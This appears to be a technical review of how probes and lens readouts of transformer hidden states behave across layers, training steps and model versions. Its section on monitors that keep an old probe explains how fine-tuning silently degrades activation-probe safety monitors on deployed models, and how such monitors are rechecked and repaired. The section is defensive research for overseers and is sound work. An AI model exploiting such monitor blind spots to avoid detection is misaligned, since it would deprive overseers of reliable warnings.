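In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, probes fitted at one layer worked well on both near and distant layers, except for the first and the last. Those two layers may be harder to probe in general. Across the six models tested, re-trained probes rarely scored below 80%, and when they did, it was mostly at the first or last layer. Štefánik and colleagues found that number information in these layers is spread over many more features, which also carry other information about the text.

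A probe fitted at one layer may rely on quirks of that layer even if some direction would work at every layer. The researchers therefore also trained probes on all layers but one and tested them on the layer left out. Accuracy was close to 100% at all intermediate layers of all six models. This is strong evidence that a single probe can work across many layers, but the test is fairly easy because the probe was trained on the layers just before and after the missing one. *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (2026) uses a harder test, training one probe on layers 20 to 31 together and testing it on each of layers 0 to 19.

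The success of number probes across layers may not extend to properties that the model has to compute. A number's value is already available in its token's embedding, so the layers only need to preserve it. Štefánik and colleagues attribute the consistency across layers mainly to the residual stream.

A model has to compute how much it prefers one task to another. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B repeatedly choose between two tasks and used its choices to calculate a preference score for each task. They then fitted linear probes to predict these scores from the hidden state at the end of the task's prompt. On new tasks, their chosen probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the actual scores. Probes generalized best at layer 32, but adding the preference direction to the hidden states changed the model's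 choices mainly at layers 17 to 26.

Probes from an early and a late layer could both predict such scores and still fail to transfer to each other. This might happen because the model represents the same preference in two formats, or because the two probes read different things. The early probe might read descriptive properties, such as a task's topic, that predict preferences fairly well, while the late probe reads the model's evaluation. The transfer matrix would look the same in both cases. Gilg and colleagues tested whether descriptive properties could explain their probe's success by comparing it with a probe on a separate text-embedding model. The language model's hidden states gave better predictions. Repeating that comparison at each layer would help distinguish the two explanations.

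The angle between two probes' directions can't replace a transfer test, because probes with perpendicular directions $w$ and $v$ can still give correlated predictions. The covariance of their predictions is $w^\top \Sigma v$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, and it can be large when different entries of the hidden state vary together.

### When "does not transfer" becomes "absent"

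In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) draw a stronger conclusion from a transfer matrix. They trained an 8-layer transformer to solve Sudoku puzzles, and it solved 97.5% of them correctly. At the token that marks the end of the given digits, they fitted 243 linear probes per layer, one for each combination of a digit and a row, column or box, to predict whether that digit is already present in that row, column or box. They trained the probes on 5,120 puzzles and tested them on 1,280.

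Probes trained on layers 4 to 7 transferred almost perfectly among those layers, but probes trained on layers 1 to 3 failed on every later layer. Kniazev and Fijalkow conclude that the representation is absent in the early layers and appears at layer 4.

The early probes' failure to transfer can't establish this, since a perfect early probe would also fail if the format changed at layer 4. The diagonal is better evidence. Re-trained probes reached a near-perfect AUC only from layer 4 on, so what a linear probe can read does change there. But an imperfect score doesn't show that the information is absent, and the transfer matrix uses a very strict score. It counts a prediction as correct only if the probes are right about a digit in all 27 rows, columns and boxes. If they were right 95% of the time on each, independently, they would get all 27 right only 25% of the time. With 90% on each,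 they would do so 6% of the time.

Another experiment in the same paper shows that this score can be misleading. The researchers applied probes fitted at the end of the given digits to later points in the solution. The share of fully correct predictions fell towards zero, but the AUC stayed at about 1.0 for layers 4 to 7. As the grid fills up, nearly every digit becomes present nearly everywhere, and the probes' fixed thresholds no longer suit the data. AUC depends only on how the probe ranks the cases, so a wrong threshold doesn't affect it. The transfer matrix across layers uses the strict score, so wrong thresholds may explain some of its failures too.

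Their causal test is also some evidence against complete absence. For a digit the model was about to place, they changed the hidden state along the probes' directions so that it resembled the state after the placement. If the model used those directions, it should then stop predicting that placement. At the three earliest depths, the digit's score fell by 9 to 15 from an average of 16.8, and the model's top prediction changed in at least 95% of cases. The score fell further in the middle of the network, by up to 25. However, the state after the placement comes from a token that names the placement, so the early directions may have carried that token's identity rather than the state of the board.

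The matrix and its diagonal support the claim that a linear probe can't read the full board state at this token before layer 4. The early layers as a whole must still contain the information, by the data-processing inequality, because probes can read it from later layers.

The way a researcher fits a probe can also make transfer fail. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) compared logistic regression with a simpler probe whose direction is the difference between the two class means, $\mu_1 - \mu_0$. A discriminant probe, which weakly regularized logistic regression resembles, instead uses

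$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

where $\Sigma$ is now the covariance within each class. Dividing by the variance gives large weights to entries that hardly vary. Suppose the classes differ by 1 in an entry with variance 1, and by 0.1 in an independent entry with variance 0.01. The weights are then 1 and 10. If both entries are higher by 0.5 at another layer, the first changes the probe's score by 0.5 and the second by 5.

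The paper tested transfer between models rather than layers. The simpler probe did better on three of five data sets, slightly better on a fourth and equally well on the last. On TruthfulQA, the final step from the discriminant probe to the simple one lowered the AUC on the original model from 0.93 to 0.87 and raised it on other models from 0.81 to 0.82. This small gain shows that the best probe for one set of hidden states needn't transfer best. Researchers normally choose the regularization that gives the best score on the diagonal, which may make scores in the rest of the matrix lower than they need to be.

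### Scores below chance

A probe that finds nothing should score about 50% on a balanced two-class task. A score far below that means the probe's answers are systematically reversed. Yuan and Vlachos (2026) report such a case in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*. They asked language models whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct almost always answered that it follows, so it got nearly all the cases where the statement did follow right and all the contradictions wrong. They trained linear probes on the early layers to predict whether the model's answer was correct, then tested the probes on the last 40% of layers.

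The error rose from 0.75% on the early layers to 86.1% on the late ones, and from 3.2% to 86.3% in Gemma-4-E4B-It. Yuan and Vlachos suggest that in the late layers, the contradictions the model gets wrong move so close to the other cases that the early probe misclassifies them. They also name other possible causes, including a general shift in the hidden states and a compression of the late layers towards a few outcomes. The early probe may also have detected signs of the answer the model was going to give rather than of its reasoning. They present the result as an observation about the readout and don't claim that the representation literally changes sign.

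Their main explanation can't account for an error of 86%. Contradictions made up between 30% and 47% of their data sets, so misclassifying all of them would produce an error of at most 47%. If the reported error covers both kinds of case, the probe must also have been wrong about most of the cases that the model got right. A shift or reversal that affects both groups would explain this better.

The result also doesn't show that the information has disappeared, because reversing the Llama probe's answers would make it right 86% of the time, which is better than always guessing the more common outcome. Yuan and Vlachos also trained a small neural network as a probe, which had an error of 83.4%, and concluded that a nonlinear probe can't recover the information either. But reversing this network's answers would also make most of them right, which undermines that conclusion. An appendix describes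 the network as trained on the late layers themselves, and if so, such a high error would be very strange. For a DeepSeek model, the reported error is 97.3% on the early layers, where the probe should do well. These figures may measure something other than ordinary probe error, so the study is a useful example of a below-chance pattern but weak evidence about its cause.

### From depth to training time

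A probe can become inaccurate at its own layer if the model's weights change. The rows and columns of the matrix then represent versions of the model rather than layers. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) fitted probes to small transformers and continued training the models without updating the probes. Within 1,500 training steps, the probes' accuracy fell to near chance for all three random seeds. Probes also failed on all six pairs of models trained from different seeds.

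The information was still there. Dingeto ran the same inputs through both versions of a model, recorded about 7,000 pairs of hidden states, and fitted an affine map from each new state $h'$ to the old one, $h \approx Ah' + b$. The map needs no labels, because the old hidden state serves as the target. With it, the old probes regained their original performance in all nine cases. If the old probe computes $w^\top h + c$, using it after the map gives

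$$w^\top(Ah' + b) + c = (A^\top w)^\top h' + (w^\top b + c)$$

This is another linear probe on the new hidden states, fitted without labels. In the three cases Dingeto examined in detail, a rotation alone recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Changes confined to one to four dimensions recovered almost nothing, and nearly full recovery required a change that also stretched the space, in 16 to 64 dimensions.

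The repair works only if the new model still holds the information in a linearly readable form. In another experiment, Dingeto trained a model to make its hidden states resemble their own reconstructions from text. Newly fitted probes also lost accuracy, so no map could have helped the old ones. Ordinary fine-tuning can have a similar effect. Dingeto first trained Pythia-160M with an extra objective to make certain words easy to read from its hidden states, and new probes reached AUCs of 0.98 and 0.99 on two groups of these words. After 250 steps of fine-tuning without that objective, new probes reached only 0.83 and 0.85.

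### Monitors that keep an old probe

Some developers use probes to monitor a deployed model, for example to flag harmful requests. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested how well such probes work after the model changes. He fitted linear probes for four properties at six layers of Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then applied them unchanged after 12 kinds of update, for 2,520 combinations in all.

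Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, did little harm. LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by adding a small trained correction to its weights, often did more harm. QLoRA, which combines the two, did the most.

| Update | Median change in AUC | Share of probes losing at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization (three types) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1% to 3% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% |
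| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% |

These losses were much smaller than the collapse in Dingeto's models, perhaps because LoRA restricts how far the weights can move. They also depended heavily on which property the probe detected. Across all updates, 57% of probes for personal information lost at least 0.05, compared with 8% of probes for requests the model should refuse.

Again, most of the information survived. In 42 cases that Duan checked, re-trained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. In a separate test, maps fitted without labels, much like Dingeto's, repaired all 111 probes that needed it. Duan counted a probe as repaired if it recovered half of the lost AUC, which is lenient, but the probes for personal information returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs made the probes worse.

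A probe that has gone out of date still produces scores, so a developer who sees fewer alarms can't tell whether the model now receives fewer harmful requests or the probe has stopped detecting them. Duan recommends rechecking every monitor after any fine-tuning and at least spot-checking it after quantization.

AUC alone isn't enough for that check, because a monitor has to work at a threshold that produces few false alarms. For probes that detect high-stakes situations, the median AUC fell by only 0.014 across all updates, but the share of cases they caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 12 percentage points. To fit the map, a developer needs the old model, or its saved hidden states and the inputs that produced them. They also need some labelled examples to test whether the repaired probe works.

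## Experiments in which the two readouts disagree

If a re-trained readout can decode an answer ten layers before the model's own head can, the layers in between may only be changing the answer's format, or they may be doing computation that the readout has learned to do itself. To tell which, researchers who got conflicting readings have skipped layers, altered hidden states or trained new models.

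### Early answers in tables

In the six tabular transformers that Balef and colleagues studied, the original decoder worked only on later layers, while decoders trained separately for each layer did well from the early layers onward. Each model receives a table in which some rows have labels and predicts the missing labels in one pass, without changing its weights. Of the 49 two-class data sets, 34 had at most 500 rows.

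Each trained decoder has the same architecture as the model's original decoder, a small network with a hidden layer, so it isn't a linear probe. In TabPFN(v2), the decoder has 768 hidden units and about 156,000 parameters. Training started from the original decoder's weights and ran for 102,400 steps on synthetic tables. Training all the decoders for one model took between 7 and 18 hours on one A100 GPU.

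The original decoder's curve suggests that the prediction forms late, while the trained decoders' curve suggests that it forms early and that the remaining layers are idle. If they are idle, a developer could remove them.

The scores at early layers are good evidence that the hidden state already contains a usable prediction, although a nonlinear decoder might perform some of the computation that later layers normally do. The decoder reads one row's hidden state at a time, has no access to the labelled rows, and was never trained on the test tables, so anything it uses about a particular table must already be in that hidden state.

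Part of the original decoder's error came from misplaced thresholds. From the middle layers on, its AUC matched that of the trained decoders, so it ranked the rows about as well, but its balanced accuracy stayed much lower because it put the boundary between the classes in the wrong place. On tasks with a numerical target, the rank correlation between predictions and true values levelled off while the errors kept shrinking. Much of what the last layers do seems to be calibration, which a decoder trained for an earlier layer can learn to do.

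To test whether the later layers are idle, the researchers skipped one layer at a time. Skipping an early layer usually did the most harm, and skipping a middle or late one did little or none. This fits the idea that later layers are idle, but it would also happen if the layers after the gap could make up for the missing one. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers applied the trained decoders to the layers after the gap. Performance often dropped right after the missing layer and recovered further on, most clearly in TabPFN(v2), whereas skipping an idle layer should cause no drop. Some of the drop could come from the decoders, which were trained only on the intact model's hidden states.

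The final experiment avoids that problem by training new models. It uses nanoTabPFN, a small copy of the TabPFN(v2) design, in three versions.

| Version | Passes through a layer | Parameters | Training time | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six layers | 6 | 3.7 million | 62 hours | Reference |
| One layer | 1 | 0.75 million | 12 hours | Clearly worse |
| One layer, looped six times | 6 | 0.75 million | 69 hours | About equal to six layers |

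The one-layer model and the looped model have the same number of parameters, so the difference between them must come from the repeated computation. Later passes improve the prediction even when they use the same weights as the first. The same pattern appeared on tasks with more than two classes and on tasks with a numerical target.

A usable prediction can exist early and still improve with further processing, so the trained decoders' early success doesn't show that the later layers are idle. The experiment doesn't show that the larger models' layers are interchangeable, though. Those models were never trained in a loop, and swapping two of their layers generally lowered performance.

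### A language model that reuses its layers

Huginn-3.5B is a language model that reuses some of its layers in a loop. Its input passes through two initial blocks, then repeatedly through four recurrent blocks, R1 to R4, and finally through two blocks called the coda. Each block is an ordinary transformer layer. With 16 repetitions, the input passes through 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 blocks. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the model uses the loop to work through a problem in steps, as other language models do in writing.

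They read the model's hidden states with the logit lens and the coda lens, neither of which involved any training. The coda lens runs the hidden state through the two final blocks before applying the output head. They gave the model 100 arithmetic questions such as "(9 + 8) * 2" and told it to answer immediately. The table shows the top five tokens from an example of each kind.

| Hidden state after | Logit lens | Coda lens |
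|---|---|---|
| R1 | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
| R4 | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

Over all 100 questions, nearly all of the coda lens's top-five tokens after R4 were the beginnings of numbers, compared with almost none of the logit lens's. After R1 and R2, the coda lens produced virtually no numbers, while a large share of the logit lens's tokens were numbers. Because the four blocks repeat, the share of number tokens for both lenses rises and falls with a period of four.

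A researcher using only the logit lens would conclude that the model's answer disappears at the end of every loop and reappears at the start of the next. The coda lens alone suggests the opposite. Each lens succeeds where the other fails, which is evidence against both conclusions. The coda computes its output from the hidden states after R4, so those states must contain what it needs to produce numbers. The logit lens reads numbers directly from the hidden state after R1, so they must be present there too.

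The likely explanation for R4 is that its output goes to both the coda and the next round's R1. Lu and colleagues suggest that this double role gives the output an unusual format. The coda received only R4's output during training, so the coda lens after R4 is a frozen readout applied at its own reference layer. The logit lens's success after R1 to R3 is harder to explain, since training never applied the output head there. Training a separate readout for each block would show whether the numbers are linearly available after all four, which neither lens can establish.

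Lu and colleagues then removed the swings by using each lens only where it worked, the logit lens after R3 and the coda lens after R4, and comparing the same block from one loop to the next. They chose 67 questions that the model answered correctly and that had a one-digit intermediate result. In "2*3+1", for example, the intermediate result is 6 and the final result is 7. If the model worked in steps, the 6 should move up the ranking before the 7. Instead, both moved up quickly in the first few loops, and the final result ranked higher. They also report that the order reverses at around the sixth loop in most examples, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that the final result consistently ranked higher.

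Lu and colleagues also tested the model's performance without any lens. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Huginn solved 3.1% with 4 loops and 4.9% with 32 when it had to answer immediately, and it did no better with up to 256. When it could write out its steps, it solved between 25% and 38%, depending on how strictly the researchers scored the answers. Extra loops are clearly no substitute for written reasoning in this model. This doesn't show how the model arrives at its correct answers, and Lu and colleagues accept that both lenses may have missed some hidden reasoning. Huginn may also be a poor model for studying hidden reasoning, because it answered only 19% of the one-digit arithmetic questions correctly.

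### Steering without a readable answer

A researcher can also test a hidden state by changing it. A function vector is a direction that makes a model perform a task when added to its hidden state. To compute one, Nadaf gave a model 15 prompts that each contained five solved examples of a task, such as naming capitals, and then the same 15 questions without examples. The vector is the difference between the average hidden states at the last token of the prompt:

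$$v_\ell = \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \text{with examples}] - \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \text{without examples}]$$

The base version of Llama-3.1-8B named the right capital 8% of the time without examples. With the best function vector, added at layer 4, it was right 88% of the time.

Nadaf tested 72 combinations of 12 tasks and six models, which were the base and instruction-tuned versions of a Llama, a Gemma and a Mistral model. Steering counted as successful if its accuracy exceeded 10%, and the logit lens if, at its best layer, the right token was among the top ten in more than 10% of cases. Steering succeeded and the logit lens failed in ten combinations. The opposite result, which Nadaf had expected to find, occurred in only three.

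The answer may never appear in the hidden states in readable form, in which case the vector works through some other channel. Or the answer may be there in a format that the output head can't decode. Nadaf tried to distinguish between these explanations with two stronger decoders.

The first, his diagonal version of the tuned lens, closed only one of 14 gaps, by raising the score for first letters in the instruction-tuned Llama from 4.7% to 12.8%.

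The change from 10 cases to 14 probably comes from one task, rewriting a phrase with the opposite sentiment. For the count of 10, Nadaf scored this task by whether the hidden state pointed towards positive or negative words, and the logit lens passed that test on every model. The count of 14 seems to use the same score as the other tasks, which is the rank of the answer's first token. The logit lens does badly on that score because a rewritten phrase can begin with almost any word.

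Nadaf's choice of lens made little difference in this comparison, with the two lenses' average scores within one percentage point of each other on each of the six models. However, their agreement is weak evidence that the format isn't the problem. A diagonal correction can't undo a rotation, and Nadaf trained the correction on only about 8,000 hidden states per layer, far fewer than the original tuned lens used. On average, the correction reduced the squared distance to the last hidden state by 25% in the Mistral models and by only 3% in the Gemma models.

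The second decoder was a network with 1,024 hidden units, trained at every other layer to predict the answer's first token. Nadaf tested it on unseen inputs and accepted a score only if it clearly beat the score of a copy trained on shuffled answers. By this standard, the decoder closed five of the ten gaps. The table gives some of the scores, with steering accuracy for comparison.

| Task and model | Steering | Logit lens | Trained network |
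|---|---|---|---|
| First letter, Gemma (instruction-tuned) | 100% | 8.1% | 91.2% |
| Capital, Llama (base) | 88% | 5.6% | 39.6% |
| Colour of an object, Llama (base) | 48% | 2.4% | 82.4%, not accepted |
| Capital, Gemma (base) | 98% | 93.3% | 0.0% |

The clearest result is for first letters in Gemma, where a nonlinear readout could recover the letter at layer 38 of 42 but the output head could not. The result for capitals in Llama is less secure because it rests on few test countries. A fifth of the task's 90 countries would give 18, and an appendix puts the number as low as ten. Each country appears in eight differently worded prompts, but these aren't independent tests. With 18 test countries, the advantage over the shuffled copy is about five countries.

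Nadaf describes the five remaining cases as "invisible to every decoder we tried". Three of them involve the colours of objects, a task with only about eight possible answers, so a network can put nearly all of the answers in its top ten without using the hidden state. The network scored high, but no higher than the shuffled copy. With so few possible answers, neither result shows whether the hidden state contains the task information.

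The results for capitals in base Gemma show another weakness of the trained network. The logit lens found 93.3% of the capitals, while the network found none. Nearly every country has a different capital, so the network usually had to predict a city that had never been a correct answer in its training. The output head, which the logit lens uses, learned about those cities in pre-training. A re-trained readout can therefore do far worse than the frozen one even when it has more capacity. The network also failed to find synonyms in Mistral, but that task has many different answers too, so the failure is only weak evidence that the synonyms are absent from the intermediate layers.

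A more basic problem is that Nadaf scored the logit lens and steering by different criteria. Nadaf applied the lens to unsteered prompts and looked for the answer's first token, but counted steering as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the next few tokens, usually five. For capitals in base Llama, the lens did best at layer 32, the last layer, where its output is the model's own next-token prediction. Its score of 5.6% there means that the unsteered model rarely begins its reply with the capital, which is unsurprising because the model is right 8% of the time.

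Nadaf also applied the logit lens after steering. For the same task, the lens's best score at any later layer was 7.8%. If those layers include the last one, the lens should have detected the capital there, unless the model usually wrote something else first or the lens was scored on the wrong form of the token, such as one without a leading space. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, by contrast, steering raised the lens's score for colours from about 1% to 92%. Nadaf suggests that function vectors write the answer into the hidden states in Mistral and redirect later computation in Llama and Gemma. Differences in how the models begin their replies could also produce this contrast.

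Some of his evidence doesn't depend on these scores. When he applied the output head to the function vectors themselves, the top tokens were mostly fragments such as "deo" and "aber", even for tasks on which steering was more than 90% accurate. This makes sense because the same vector is used for every country, so it can't contain any particular capital. The later layers have to combine it with the country in the prompt. Successful steering at layer 4 therefore shows that an instruction to name the capital can be added there, but it gives no reason to expect the capital itself to be readable at that layer.

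### Middle layers that make better embeddings

In Nadaf's experiments, the logit lens usually did best between layers 28 and 42, near the end of the network. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, found that the best layer was often near the middle. They used each layer's hidden states as embeddings, which are vectors that represent a whole text, and tested them on 32 English tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, and the average advantage ranged from 2% to 16% in absolute terms. The models included transformers such as Pythia, Llama 3 and BERT, as well as Mamba, which is not a transformer.

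The embedding results are compatible with the logit lens results because the two concern different targets. The embedding results could suggest that the second half of a language model damages its representations, while the logit lens suggests that the answer takes shape in those layers. The logit lens uses the output head, which predicts the next token, whereas the embedding tasks involve things like sorting customer requests by intent or finding duplicate questions. A hidden state from which the model is about to predict the word "the" may hold less accessible information about the topic than one ten layers earlier.

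The difference seems to depend more on what is being read out than on whether the readout is re-trained at each layer. Only 10 of the 32 tasks are ordinary classification tasks, which need a trained classifier. The others include clustering, ranking and judging sentence similarity, which are usually done by comparing embeddings directly, for example by cosine similarity. That comparison has no trained parameters and is the same at every layer, so it is a kind of frozen readout. The tuned lens, by contrast, has its own parameters at each layer, yet its next-token predictions tend to improve up to the last layer.

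Skean and colleagues looked for an explanation in how widely the hidden states spread out. For the tokens of one prompt, they computed the matrix of dot products between all pairs of hidden states and took its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. The spread is

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

If all the hidden states point in the same direction, there is a single nonzero eigenvalue and $S$ is zero. If $N$ hidden states have equal length and are at right angles to each other, $S$ is $\log N$. In Pythia-410M, $S$ fell sharply in the middle layers. Skean and colleagues interpret the dip as compression, in which the model discards detail and keeps what is useful for many tasks.

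They found that this measure and several others were strongly associated with task performance across Pythia's layers. This only weakly supports the explanation, because any two quantities that change direction around the middle of the same network will be associated. They also attribute the dip to autoregressive training, in which a model learns to predict the next item in a sequence from the earlier ones. But BERT's intermediate layers outperform its last one, even though BERT isn't trained that way and shows only mild compression.

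Image models fit their account better. With probes for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, four vision transformers that weren't trained autoregressively improved through to the last layer, while AIM, which learns to predict the next patch of an image, did best in the middle. One of the four, ViT, learned from labelled images, so its training target was close to the probe's and one would expect its last layer to do best. The other three learned without labels and still improved through to the last layer, so a mismatch between the training target and the probe's target doesn't always favour the middle layers.

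### Human or AI text

A model's own answer to a question is also a readout of its hidden states, and it can disagree with a probe. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked language models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. The study covered six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions, which were trained further to become assistants. The texts were chat messages, newspaper articles and summaries of textbook chapters. Students wrote the chat messages for the study, so no model could have seen them before.

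Linear probes on the models' hidden states separated human from AI texts well. The models' answers did not, and they often ranked human texts as more AI-like than the AI texts. The two readouts would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether the models can tell the difference.

Simple classifiers that used only short word sequences also separated the texts well, so it is not very surprising that the hidden states contain enough information for the probes to succeed. The more interesting questions are why the model doesn't use this information in its answers, and whether post-training changes the information or how the model uses it.

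Laubrock used signal detection theory, which separates a judge's ability to tell two things apart from a preference for one answer. If $H$ is the share of AI texts that a model calls AI, and $F$ the share of human texts that it calls AI, the standard measure of sensitivity is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a proportion to the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. A model that calls 10% of both kinds of text AI has a strong preference for "human" and a sensitivity of zero. If it calls 7% of AI texts and 20% of human texts AI, $d'$ is about −0.63. A preference for one answer can't produce a negative value by itself, so the model must be using evidence in the wrong direction.

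Both problems appeared in a pilot test with commercial models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote some of the AI messages but labeled at most 14% of its own as AI. Yet its confidence ratings ranked the messages fairly well, with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90 depending on the prompt. Its main problem was an extreme bias toward answering "human". GPT-5.4-mini's ratings mostly ranked the messages in the wrong order, with an AUC between 0.20 and 0.34.

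Post-training made the open models worse at this task, lowering $d'$ by 0.34 on average across model families. Under the usual assumptions, a drop of that size would take a judge from chance, an AUC of 0.5, to about 0.41.

Laubrock also tested whether probes transfer between the base and post-trained versions of a model. If a base model's probe still works after post-training, worse answers must come from how the model uses the direction that the probe reads. Laubrock concludes that post-training mainly changed how the models turn their representations into answers, though in several cases it changed the representations too. This broadly agrees with work by Kissane and colleagues (2024), which Laubrock cites as evidence that representations from pre-training largely carry over to the post-trained model.

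More direct evidence came from swapping parts between versions of the same model. For two of the models, the developers had published a version after each stage of post-training. Most of the harm occurred during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learns to imitate example dialogues. Laubrock joined the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of another and found that the weights responsible for the harm were in the early layers. Laubrock also copied hidden states between versions. From the middle of the network on, copying the states at the positions after the text, where the question is, transferred the change in the answers, but copying the states of the text itself did not. In earlier layers, the states of the text also contributed in one of the two models.

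The effect also occurs when post-training improves answers. Laubrock repeated the comparison with true and false statements, some of them containing a negation. In every model, probes scored at or near the maximum at identifying whether a statement was true. Several base models failed to use this information in their answers. Post-training improved those answers from poor to good, while a probe's score would have barely changed.

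In a last experiment, Laubrock fine-tuned models on otherwise identical data with and without 2,000 correctly labelled examples of human and AI news texts. The examples improved the answers on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed them on chat messages. A probe trained on news texts in the base model showed the same reversal on chat messages. The probe had therefore found a direction that the model could learn to use from a small number of examples, and using it produced the same errors. Probes at the text positions changed little during this training, which supports the view that the examples mostly taught the model to use information it already had.

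## When a re-trained probe learns the task by itself

Laubrock's probes could tell human from AI texts, but so could simple classifiers that used only short word sequences. A high probe score therefore doesn't always mean that the network has done any of the computation for the task. A researcher re-trains a probe on labelled examples at every layer, and the input can be identified from a language model's hidden states at nearly every layer. With enough examples, the probe can learn the task from the labels.

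### Scores that owe little to the layer

A probe with many parameters and few training examples can fit its training data whatever the labels are. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) fitted linear probes to 8,192-dimensional hidden states using only 100 prompts. Testing on held-out data reveals this kind of overfitting, but not whether a probe has learned a pattern that holds for new examples and has little to do with the layer.

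Repeated inputs are a common reason that a re-trained probe learns the task by itself. In a part-of-speech data set, most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences, and most words nearly always have the same part of speech. A probe that can identify the word can therefore memorize its usual part of speech during training and use that to label the word in new sentences.

The labels may also be easy to guess, as in Nadaf's colour task. The trained networks had the right answer in their top ten for 82% to 88% of objects, depending on the model. Copies trained on shuffled answers did so for 88% to 99%.

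The model's own output head can't learn any of these tricks, because the researcher doesn't train it on the task's labels. A frozen probe can learn them while it is being fitted at the reference layer, and its curve can then be misleading. If the probe learned a dictionary there, its curve shows where the other layers represent the word's identity in the same format.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang measure how much a probe can memorize by giving it a task that it can't solve in any other way. For parts of speech, the procedure has four steps:

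1. For every distinct word in the data, draw one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, with the same frequencies as in the real data.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence.
3. Train a new probe of the same design on the same hidden states, using the random tags.
4. Subtract its accuracy on held-out sentences from the real probe's accuracy. The difference is the selectivity.

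If the control task randomly assigns "dog" the adverb tag, "dog" counts as an adverb everywhere. The network can't have learned these random assignments, so the probe has to identify each word and memorize its tag. The best possible control accuracy is the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus lucky guesses on the rest.

Hewitt and Liang used 39,832 training sentences and the first layer of ELMo.

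| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the control task. Even the linear probe memorized most of the control task's random tags. The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how much a probe memorizes, since the probe with 10 hidden units has about a quarter as many weights as the full linear probe and still memorized more.

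Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs and hidden units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time. It didn't reliably improve selectivity, which fell from 4.2 to 3.4 for the probe with two hidden layers. Smaller hidden layers, fewer training sentences and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) all worked better, though only at some settings.

Hewitt and Liang also built a control for the harder task of finding which word each word depends on grammatically. They randomly assigned each distinct word to point to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer was right 92.3% of the time on the real task and 93.0% on the control. When they chose its weight decay for selectivity, its accuracy on the real task fell to 90.5%, slightly below the 91.0% of a simpler probe tuned the same way. A probe with two hidden layers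 still reached 92.8%, so the nonlinear probes kept some of their advantage.

Low selectivity doesn't prove that a probe memorized the real task. Hewitt and Liang cite work from 2017 in which networks that could fit random labels still learned real patterns when there were any. Selectivity measures how much a probe could have learned by itself, which may be more than it did. Researchers who, like Pimentel and colleagues, want to estimate all the information in a layer therefore have little reason to prefer a selective probe to a more accurate one.

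Selectivity can reverse a comparison between layers. The table gives the linear probe's results for both ELMo layers and for an untrained network with ELMo's word embeddings and random weights above them.

| Hidden states | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

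The first layer is ahead by 0.6 points in accuracy, but the second is ahead by 5.4 points in selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer are more accurate because they can identify the word more easily, and that the second layer may represent parts of speech at least as well.

This is plausible, but the selectivity curve can't establish it. Selectivity rose only because control accuracy fell by 6.0 points, and accuracy on the real task also fell slightly. If a layer encoded word identity less well and grammar no better, its selectivity could still rise. Hewitt and Liang also say that the second layer was more selective for every probe on both tasks, but in their own figures for grammatical dependence, the simpler probe's selectivity was 6.7 at the first layer and 6.2 at the second.

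### Untrained networks and smaller training sets

The untrained network scored 96.3%, so judged by accuracy alone, ELMo's second layer seems to have learned almost nothing about parts of speech. Training made a clearer difference on grammatical dependence, where the simpler probe scored 79.9% on the untrained network, 89.7% on ELMo's first layer and 84.5% on its second.

Subtracting the probe's score on an untrained copy of the network, layer by layer, removes what the probe can get from the input and the architecture alone. For parts of speech, this leaves 0.9 points at ELMo's first layer and 0.3 at its second, and for dependence it leaves 9.8 and 4.6. The first layer is higher on both tasks by this measure, but not by selectivity.

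Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, had already found that probes identified parts of speech nearly as well from untrained networks as from trained ones. According to Hewitt and Liang, the trained networks moved clearly ahead when the probe had less training data. Memorizing words takes more examples than learning a general rule, because the probe has to see each word. Zhang and Bowman also trained probes to identify nearby words and found that these did best on the untrained networks. They concluded that the trained networks' advantage on parts of speech came from linguistic knowledge, since memorizing words would have favoured the untrained ones.

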